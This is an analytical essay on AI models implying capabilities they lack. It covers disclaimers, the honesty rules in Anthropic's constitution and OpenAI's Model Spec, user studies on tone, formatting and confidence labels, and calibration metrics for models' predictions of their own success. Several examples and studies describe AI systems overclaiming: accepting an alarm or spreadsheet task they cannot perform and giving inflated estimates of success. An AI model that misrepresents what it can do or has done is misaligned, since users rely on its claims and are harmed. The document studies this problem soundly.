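An attempt seems to count as an experiment only if the user understands it as a trial and can tell if it fails. Broken code fails its tests, but a bad contract review can look just like a good one, so "have a go at checking this contract" is less of an experiment than it sounds. The spreadsheet of jiu-jitsu black belts meets neither condition. The editor had asked for a finished file, and for a day he couldn't tell whether the work was slow or wasn't being done at all.

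### Whether a general notice is enough

ChatGPT displays a notice that it "can make mistakes", and other assistants have similar notices. Some people think this is enough, because the notice is true, appears near the conversation and applies to every reply. No developer could list everything a general-purpose model does badly, and any such list would be out of date within weeks. An adult who has read the notice and still signs a contract based on the model's answer has knowingly taken a risk.

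The opposing view is that a general notice does not cancel a specific implication. To cancel the implication that the garage is open, the passer-by has to say something about the garage. If the passer-by added only "I am sometimes wrong", the driver would still expect to find it open. The word "mistakes" also suggests that the model does the task and occasionally gets it wrong, so a user could accept that a timer may be a second out without suspecting that there is no timer.

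The notice is also the same for every request, so it doesn't help users distinguish tasks the model can do from tasks it can't. Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of one user's tasks and at none of another's. "Can make mistakes" is true for both. If both users lower their expectations from 95% to 90%, the first expects too little and the second still expects far too much.

In commercial law, a general notice such as "as is" can remove an implied warranty without naming a single defect. But such a disclaimer determines who bears a loss. It can take away a buyer's right to damages without changing what he believes, and we are judging a response by what its reader believes. These notices often come with advice to check important information. That advice has more content, but it helps only people who are able to check, and the illustrator consulted the model because she couldn't.

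So a general notice deserves some weight for the actor's age, little for the contract and none for the alarm. Experiments with users are needed to measure how much it lowers people's expectations.

Those who think the general notice counts have one good reply left, which is that models would otherwise have to attach a warning to everything, and readers would learn to skip the warnings. Developers take this seriously. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a March 2026 update as reducing unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its assistant Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself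 than about the person asking. They present this as their current understanding of training and offer no experiment to support it.

A reply needs a specific qualification only when the user has a clear purpose, relies on the model, and would otherwise expect much more than the model can deliver. Most replies don't meet all three conditions, so rejecting the general notice doesn't mean putting a warning in every reply.

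### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published the current version of the constitution in January 2026. It bars Claude from trying to create false impressions of itself or the world, including through actions, technically true statements and, using Grice's term, "misleading implicature". A Claude model with no alarm could therefore break the rule by saying "Sleep well!", even though the phrase states nothing false.

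However, the rule covers only attempts to mislead, so it depends on something like intent. A model that has no information that it lacks an alarm would not be attempting to mislead its user by promising one, but the user would still miss the train. Askell and colleagues come closer to a warranty when they ask for calibrated uncertainty and tell Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. If a model's confidence matched its success rate and showed in its replies, it would rarely overclaim.

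OpenAI's Model Spec treats the matter more as a set of rules. The October 2025 version required the assistant to say explicitly when an instruction was beyond its capabilities, and then to follow the remaining instructions. This requirement, which applies to the alarm case, was in a section with "root" authority, so neither users nor developers could override it.

For questions that are merely difficult, that version ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then scores 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, on average, and a hedged answer scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* −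 1. Hedging is better than not answering once *p* passes 50%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one once *p* passes 75%. If a confident wrong answer scored −10, the second threshold would rise to 90%. The right scores depend on the user's purpose. A wrong answer does much more harm to the illustrator than to the person watching a film, so an 80% chance of being right could justify an unhedged answer to the film viewer but not to the illustrator.

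The same version counted "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the model could have offered something. For a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI preferred a reply that admitted the model had not confidently solved it and then gave a best guess. This protects against underclaiming but is hard to reconcile with the ranking, which places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. The preference and the ranking are consistent only if the guess has a fair chance of being right or the user gains something from seeing the working. Neither condition can be met when a user asks for an alarm the model can't set, because a guess can't replace the alarm.

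Ranking answers also fails to detect an overclaim when the model guesses correctly, because the reply counts as a confident right answer and ranks first.

OpenAI has changed the Spec three times since. According to OpenAI's release notes, it added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on 18 August 2026. On 29 October it reorganised the whole document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The word "does" is important for implied claims because it covers the work as well as the answer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision dropped most of the rules on style. The ranking and the "too hard" example should therefore be checked against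 the current text before they are relied on.

The overall approach seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He still sees rules of action in OpenAI's document and an emphasis on character in Anthropic's. He also complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. For implied claims, useful examples would be ones like the illustrator who mentions her solicitor.

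Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI tested its models across the whole Spec and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out in March 2026. Those figures average over everything the Spec covers, including personality and tone, so a model could score 87% and still agree to wake a user up when it has no way to do so.

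## How to measure what users infer from tone, format and willingness

Only an experiment can show what users actually believe after reading a reply, because a rater can only judge what the reply gives a reasonable user grounds to believe. In the basic design, a researcher takes one reply, makes a second version that differs in a single cue, and randomly assigns people to read one or the other. The researcher then records how likely readers think the model is to succeed, whether they act on the reply, or both.

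### Changing one cue at a time

For the illustrator's contract, both versions would report the same findings, one in a table with ticks and the other in a plain paragraph. The researcher might ask readers, "If this assistant reviewed 100 contracts like this one, in how many would it catch every term that could hurt the client?" The average answer for each version is its conveyed confidence, and the difference between the averages is the effect of the table.

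Readers may greatly overestimate the model even when the difference between formats is small. If readers of the table answer 85 and readers of the paragraph answer 80, the table adds only five points, but both figures could be far above the model's success rate. It also helps to show a third group only the request. If they answer 80 as well, the paragraph added nothing, and people already had that expectation before seeing a reply.

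It is hard to change a reply's tone or length without also changing its content. "Clause 7 may be unusual" is a hedge, but it also gives information about clause 7, and a longer reply usually contains more reasons. Researchers can keep the content nearly fixed by swapping single words and having someone check that the facts haven't changed.

Reliance means acting on a reply instead of checking it or doing the job another way. Researchers can use a game with points to infer how likely a person thinks a model is to be right. Suppose a player gains one point for relying on a right answer, loses *L* points for relying on a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking the answer up. If the player thinks the model has a probability *p* of being right, relying earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% when *L* is 1 and 75% when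 *L* is 3, so someone who relies on the model when *L* is 1 but looks the answer up when *L* is 3 presumably thinks *p* is between 50% and 75%. This assumes that the player cares about points and doesn't know the answer. People also rely on things because they are busy, so it helps to ask players to estimate *p* too.

In many studies, participants instead rate how much they trust the assistant, say from 1 to 7. These ratings have no unit, so they can't be compared with a success rate. Two people who both expect the model to succeed 60% of the time might choose 3 and 6.

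Trust ratings can also miss an effect altogether. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict. They had planted errors in much of the reasoning by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

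Confident wording had an estimated effect of zero on trust compared with neutral wording, but it cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% (a log-odds coefficient of −0.49). For a reader with a 50% chance of reporting an error under neutral wording, confident wording would lower that chance to about 38%. Measuring trust alone would not have revealed this effect. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, and readers reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

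In that experiment, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), so people may have been rating whether the model shared their opinion. They also noticed 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the omissions. This is a problem for the illustrator, because a contract review mostly fails by leaving something out.

### Tone and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments closest to this procedure, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, then had the model write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 participants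 judged 40 questions.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers measured this by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the gap between the estimates in each band and the share of answers that were right. For GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 percentage points, and it was similar whether or not people thought they knew the subject.

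The size of that overestimate depends partly on how the researchers chose their questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the set correctly. Someone who knew from experience that a model is usually right would still have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

The finding on discrimination doesn't have this problem. The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.6. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers.

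In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. They gave higher estimates after reading "I am somewhat sure" than "I am not sure", and higher ones still after "I am sure". For each increase, the Bayes factor was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none.

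Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, also raised estimates compared with short ones of 24 to 34 words (a Bayes factor of 25). But they didn't help people identify wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and its level of certainty.

The content varied somewhat between styles because the models wrote each version themselves. In one example about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version includes a suggestion that the carts might end up moving in different directions, which gives readers a (bad) reason for doubt as well as a hedge. The long explanations also contained arguments missing from the short ones. A psychologist would want to separate the effect of more words from the effect of more arguments, but this matters less for measuring an implied claim, since a model that habitually writes long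 explanations will raise its users' estimates either way.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its own probability, by keeping only the judgments in which the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved, but the participants' own answers to the questions did not, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A hedge is most useful to someone who can consult another source, such as a solicitor. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the work as a way to help users gauge uncertainty. That description is fair, but better decisions do not follow automatically.

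A more certain tone doesn't always persuade people more. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants rated each one again after reading an AI's response, which came in one of two levels of detail and one of three tones: hedged, plain or emphatic. The study measured how far each person's rating moved towards the AI's side.

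Plain responses moved people 5.84 points further than hedged ones, and emphatic responses moved them only 3.42 points further. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic ones were not. So deleting "without a doubt" from a reply may not make it sound any less confident. The model used the plain tone by default, which suggests that an ordinary sentence without a hedge already sounds confident to most readers.

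More detailed responses added 3.72 points. Detail here meant extra facts, citations and statistics, which are closer to content than to style. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment does not show whether people moved too far.

These sliders measure how likely readers think a claim is to be true, which can be converted into how reliable they think the AI is. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true, the AI endorses it, and the reader moves to 70%. The odds have gone from 2:3 to 7:3, an increase by a factor of 3.5. If the reader follows Bayes' rule and thinks the AI is equally reliable on true and false claims, they are treating it as right with probability *r*, where *r*/(1 − *r*) = 3.5, so *r* is about 78%. Wu and colleagues did not make this conversion, though they recorded both of the numbers it needs. It also requires checking that readers understood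 the response, because in almost a tenth of the trials they misread which side the AI was on.

Whether a hedge is in the first person can matter too. Wu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to follow wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "it is unclear whether..." may not have the same effect.

### Confidence labels

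A developer could leave the wording alone and put a label under each reply. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who use generative AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage, icons for its sources, a sentence about how much sources agreed, or no label.

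The labels had little effect on people's ratings. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low averaged 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The percentages shown were 85% and 30%, so anyone who read them as the chance of a right answer should have changed their rating a lot. The gap between high and low did not detectably depend on the form of the indicator.

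Correctness made an equally small difference. Across all conditions, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

This result may differ from the strong effects of "I am sure" and "I am not sure" because the studies had different designs. Steyvers and colleagues showed every participant in their second experiment a mixture of sure and unsure explanations, which draws attention to the contrast. Warren and colleagues showed each person a single reply, so nobody could compare. A regular user sees many replies over weeks, and probably notices such differences more than Warren's participants did and less than Steyvers's did. Researchers who want to predict the effect of a change in a real product should show people the mixture of wordings that the product would produce.

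People also disagree about what a label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users before the experiment. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. She inferred from the label that the chatbot could verify its answers, an ability it may not have had.

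After participants gave their ratings, the researchers told them whether the answer was right. The type of indicator then no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but whether the answer was right had a very large one. Someone who asks for a four o'clock alarm finds out at four whether it was set, but the illustrator may not find out that her answer was wrong until a client uses the clause against her.

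### Formatting

The evidence on formatting is weaker because the two largest recent analyses are correlational. They compare existing model replies, which differed in more than their formatting.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Up to four of 21 models answered each prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote them. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Answers with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more refusals or disclaimers scored 2.14 points lower.

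This kind of score combines everything that people like about an answer. But participants also rated particular qualities of the answer they had chosen, and those ratings come closer to measuring an implied claim. They tended to rate longer answers as more "factual and informative" and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Both associations were small. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in perceived factuality, and the corresponding figure for lists and helpfulness was 0.07.

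The wording of the first question makes even that result hard to interpret. A longer answer usually contains more information, so people could reasonably rate it higher for being "factual and informative" without thinking it more likely to be true. A better survey would have asked about accuracy alone.

Later in the conversations, participants chose between two answers from the same model. Longer answers still tended to score higher, but the association fell to 1.84 points. This comparison controls better for differences between models, though a model's longer answer may still be its better one.

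*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes on 116 more recent models from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When list items were the only formatting feature in the analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more of them had 16.8% higher odds of winning. After the researchers accounted for other formatting, length and vocabulary, that figure fell to 1.7% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from features that tend to accompany them.

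The association with bold text weakened less, and with everything else included, bold text still raised the odds of winning by 11.0%. In an otherwise even contest, the bolder answer would win about 52.6% of the time. The association was much smaller in conversations with several turns. This is consistent with people discounting bold text once they have read more, but doesn't prove it, because users chose for themselves whether to continue.

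A vote doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. A voter may prefer bold text because it makes a page easier to scan, without believing that the model is more capable. An experiment could separate the two explanations fairly easily, because a program can strip out the bold and the headings without changing a word. Half the participants would read the formatted text, half would read the plain text, and both groups would estimate the model's chance of being right.

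This wouldn't work for every kind of formatting. The quarter-mile splits in the invented reply to Husk are content as well as layout, so removing them changes what the model said. In that case, the fair comparison is with a reply that gives only the total time.

### Greetings, warmth and accepted tasks

The best-known experiments on offers of help are in *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), where people played a trivia game with several AI agents. Players saw a question and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could either rely on the agent, gaining or losing points depending on whether it was right, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points. Fifty people took part in each experiment. In one, they played with two agents that were identical except that one began half its replies with a greeting.

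The greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.68%. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect, at 2.87%, and "I'm here to help" had almost no effect, at 0.13%. An offer to assist with the question, the greeting closest to claiming an ability, raised reliance by 1.73%. It also made the agent seem a little more competent and rather less human.

The abstract gives a much larger figure, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a greeting: people relied 30% more on agents they perceived as more competent. This is a correlation, because it compares players grouped by how they rated the agent afterwards. Players may well have rated an agent as competent because they had already decided to rely on it.

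Hiding the answer isolates the cue, since players have nothing else to judge. But a greeting before a trivia answer is very different from "Sleep well!" in reply to a request for an alarm. In ordinary use, the reader could also judge the answer that follows the greeting, whereas when a model agrees to do something later, the user has only that agreement to judge.

Studies of warmth more generally have had mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in Britain an expert recommendation about a fictional flood barrier, then had them chat with a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued against the recommendation. In some conditions the assistant praised participants' questions and used emojis, and in some it related its explanations to their job or hobbies.

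Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. It reduced the drop in people's confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale, a standardised effect of −0.150. The experiment was likely to detect only effects of 0.20 or more, so that estimate could easily be off. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision or how much they trusted the assistant. In every condition, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, so even a neutral assistant was quite influential.

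The experiment doesn't settle whether length affects persuasion, because length changed along with style. The personalised answers were about 21 words longer than the others. When the researchers added length and readability to their analysis, the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer significant, but the interaction between them was.

It would be easy to test what users infer when an assistant accepts a task it can't do, because the replies have little other content to hold constant. Participants could ask an assistant to alert them in ten minutes while they worked on a puzzle, with a payment that depended on stopping in time. Each group would get one of three replies: "Good luck with the puzzle!", "I'll alert you in ten minutes", or "Good luck, but watch the clock, because I can't alert you." Participants would estimate their chance of getting an alert, and the researcher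 would count how often they looked at the clock. If the first two groups gave similar estimates and looked at the clock equally rarely, participants would be inferring nearly as much from the cheerful reply as from the explicit promise.

The same setup could test subtler signs that work is under way. ChatGPT told the spreadsheet editor that it would assume six columns unless he objected. Comparing versions with and without that remark would show how much it added to his belief that a spreadsheet was coming.

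Developers also need to measure what users infer from refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) asked participants whether refusals made them question an AI system's reliability and whether they saw refusals as a sign of failure. Agreement was slightly higher for the first. These questions measure general attitudes, though. To measure underclaiming, a developer would have to ask how likely people think the model is to succeed at the task it has just refused.

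### From one answer to a belief about ability

Nearly all of these studies measure whether people believe or prefer a particular answer, not whether they believe the model is capable. A reader may accept "54" as the actor's age because it sounds about right, yet think the model is generally poor with dates. Steyvers and colleagues were surprised by how few researchers had studied people's confidence in answers, and even fewer have studied beliefs about ability.

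*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measures beliefs about ability directly. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each task. Across 7,200 trials, participants estimated its accuracy, decided whether to accept its output, and learned from the results.

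People carried part of their estimate of the AI's ability from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. A user whose estimate rises from 70 to 90 while fixing grammar would begin planning a trip with an estimate six to eight points higher than if it had stayed at 70, even though they had learned nothing about the AI's travel planning. People also revised their estimates at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes, so a mistaken first impression would take a while to correct.

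The study also supports using estimates of success as a measure, because participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output, ahead of their confidence in themselves. But participants formed those beliefs by watching the AI succeed and fail, and did not have to judge it by its tone or formatting. It remains unclear whether impressions based on tone or formatting spread from one task to another in the same way.

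*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, by Vafa and colleagues, people were good at predicting how another person would do on a task from that person's performance on a different one, but poor at doing the same for a language model. In the other, by Dreyfuss and Raux, people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for a model. A listener who hears fluent, confident speech from a model may likewise assume that it can run a timer, because a person who can talk like that can also read a clock.

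*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people expect human-like interfaces to be more capable than machine-like ones. It also cites evidence that people tend to think a model either can or can't do something. If so, some people's beliefs aren't precise enough for a question about 100 contracts. Researchers could check whether the answers cluster near 0 and 100, in which case an average of 60 would describe almost nobody.

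An experiment should at least have participants judge the answer and the model's ability separately. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) does something similar. Ninety people each rated the accuracy of ten statements from a data-analysis chatbot, shown with citations, code snippets or no explanation, and then rated the reliability of the whole system. All ten statements were correct, so the design can't reveal overestimation, and its seven-point accuracy scale, like a trust rating, has no unit.

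To measure an implied claim, the second question should name a kind of task and ask for a number. After reading the contract review, participants could estimate how many of 100 similar contracts the model would handle properly, and then how many of 100 leases or tax returns. The answers about leases and tax returns would show how much a table with ticks raises expectations of work the model hasn't attempted.

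## How to measure whether a model can predict its own success

Researchers can measure a model's self-estimate more easily than users' beliefs, because they can ask the model for a number. They ask for its probability of success before, during or after an attempt, grade the attempt separately, and compare the estimates with the grades.

### Asking for a probability and grading the attempt

The question has to specify what counts as success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models a programming problem, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely they would be to solve it correctly in a single attempt. The models had to reply with only a percentage. Separately, the researchers asked the models to solve the problem and tested their code.

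For the illustrator's contract, an evaluator might ask the model "How likely are you to find every term that could hurt the client?" and have a solicitor grade the review. "How confident are you?" would be too vague, because nobody could later check an answer of 80%.

It is hard to get an estimate from a reasoning model before it attempts the task, because it writes out its working before it replies and can solve a short problem while it is supposed to be estimating. Moran and Whiting (*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, 2026) found reasoning models doing this on mathematics problems. Such an estimate may be accurate, but it takes about as much computation as an attempt. Barkan and colleagues prevented models from solving short tasks early by setting their reasoning allowance to zero. Long tasks don't require this precaution, since a model can't repair a large program without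 opening its files.

During a long task, researchers can ask the model at fixed points, such as after each use of a tool, how likely it is to succeed. They can ask for a final estimate after it submits its work but before it sees the grade.

A single attempt shows only whether the model succeeded that time. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models attempt each task 32 times, so the researchers could compare a model's stated chance of success, such as 88%, with how often it actually succeeded on that task.

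Researchers also need a rule for replies that contain no number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) counts them as estimates of 50%. In one test, only 8% of an untrained model's replies gave a number in the right format, and its estimates scored no better than guessing. That score mostly reflects the missing numbers, so it helps to also report the share of usable replies.

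### Four scores for one set of predictions

Suppose a model reviews ten contracts. Before each review it gives the probability that it will find every harmful term, and a solicitor then grades the review. These are the invented results:

| Self-estimate | Reviews | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of tasks, *p*ᵢ is the estimate for task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed.

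Mean overconfidence is the average estimate minus the success rate:

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

The estimates average 64% and the model succeeded half the time, so its mean overconfidence is 14 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this score. The model's estimates were too low for the two contracts it marked 20%, which hides some of its overestimates for the others.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It is the average gap that Steyvers and colleagues calculated for readers' estimates. Researchers ignore the sign of the gap in each band, or bin, and weight it by the number of tasks:

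ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*p̄*ₖ − *ȳ*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of tasks in bin *k*, *p̄*ₖ is their average estimate and *ȳ*ₖ is their success rate. With one bin for each row of the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.26. The result depends partly on how the bins are chosen. Some researchers use ten bins of equal width and others put an equal number of predictions in each, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Success rates in small bins are also noisy. One more failure among the contracts marked 20% would have lowered that bin's success rate from 50% to zero.

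The Brier score is the average squared error:

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A success marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a failure marked 90% adds 0.81. The sum for the ten reviews is 2.76, which gives a score of 0.276. Estimating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so these estimates are slightly worse than uninformative ones.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *q*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33.

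AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is Steyvers and colleagues' AUC, applied to the model's own estimates:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

In this formula, *p*⁺ is the estimate for a randomly chosen success and *p*⁻ is the estimate for a randomly chosen failure. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 13 pairs and the same estimate in seven. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 16.5/25, or 0.66. Guessing would give 0.5.

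So the estimates help to rank the contracts even though they are poor probabilities. Subtracting 14 points from each would remove the mean overconfidence and lower the ECE to 0.18, but the AUROC would stay at 0.66 because the order wouldn't change. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent's stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibrating before anyone treats it as a probability.

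### Why early results looked promising

Much of the early optimism came from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the probability that the model assigned to each lettered option as its next word, rather than asking it to state a percentage. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, and calibration generally improved with size.

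The researchers then introduced P(IK), the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, where IK stands for "I know". To find the true value, they had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the true P(IK) was two-thirds. They added an output to the model and trained it to predict this figure from the question alone. On trivia questions held back from training, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864.

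The results were weaker on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, the same predictor still discriminated very well on arithmetic (AUROC 0.928). But on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than always predicting 50%. It gave low probabilities to nearly every question on that test, including ones the model could answer. Calibration also became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in multiple-choice questions.

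Users can't see either kind of probability. If they ask how likely the assistant is to be right, the model writes a number as text. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten fairly small open models for such numbers before they answered factual questions. Without special training, the models gave numbers that had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). So the title of Kadavath and colleagues' paper doesn't mean that an assistant can simply tell users what it knows.

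### When failure costs a dollar

Barkan and colleagues tested the stated estimates of Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python problems. Every model solved fewer problems than its estimates predicted. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates contained some information about which problems they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs. The researchers found no such trend among the Llama or GPT models, several of which had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models.

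They then tested the estimates in business decisions. A model was offered nine contracts one at a time, each for one programming problem. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned one dollar, a wrong one lost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model could see all its previous decisions and results, and its instructions warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Half of the problems were solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

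Each model played 512 of these nine-contract games. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers. Its profits rose because it declined more of the problems it was less sure about. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing solvable problems from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above the true figure of 50%.

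The models' decisions were consistent with their estimates of success. A contract that wins or loses a dollar breaks even at a 50% chance of success, as in the points game for measuring reliance, but a cautious player sets a higher threshold for accepting. For each model and each level of winnings, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions.

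They also used the thresholds to calculate how risk-averse the models were. At the threshold *t*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so *t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*), where *u*(*w*) is the value of having *w* dollars. If *t* were 70%, for example, gaining a dollar would be worth three-sevenths as much as avoiding the loss of one. All the models were risk-averse, which partly offset their overconfidence.

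The finding that the models were approximately rational depends on the reply format. The model had to write its estimate and then its decision on the same line, and a model that has just written "85%" is unlikely to continue with "NO". It might decide differently if it were not asked for an estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) leaves open the related possibility that a model's decision to answer reflects an internal probability better than its stated confidence does.

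The choice of problems also limits what the game can show about self-knowledge. The researchers drew them from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore have played perfectly just by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general, without any information about itself.

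### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues found that models' estimates of their own success did not reliably improve as they got further into a task, though the researchers had expected them to. The study tested ten models on 499 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use tools up to 70 times per repair and gave a new estimate after every use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

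The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in the task and then declined. Their confidence rose quickly for repairs that would succeed, but it also rose, more slowly, for repairs that would fail, which eventually made the two groups harder to tell apart.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second copy of the model, which had not done the work, made the estimates. Before the attempt, it could read the problem and the existing code but not run anything. During the attempt, it read a record of the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes).

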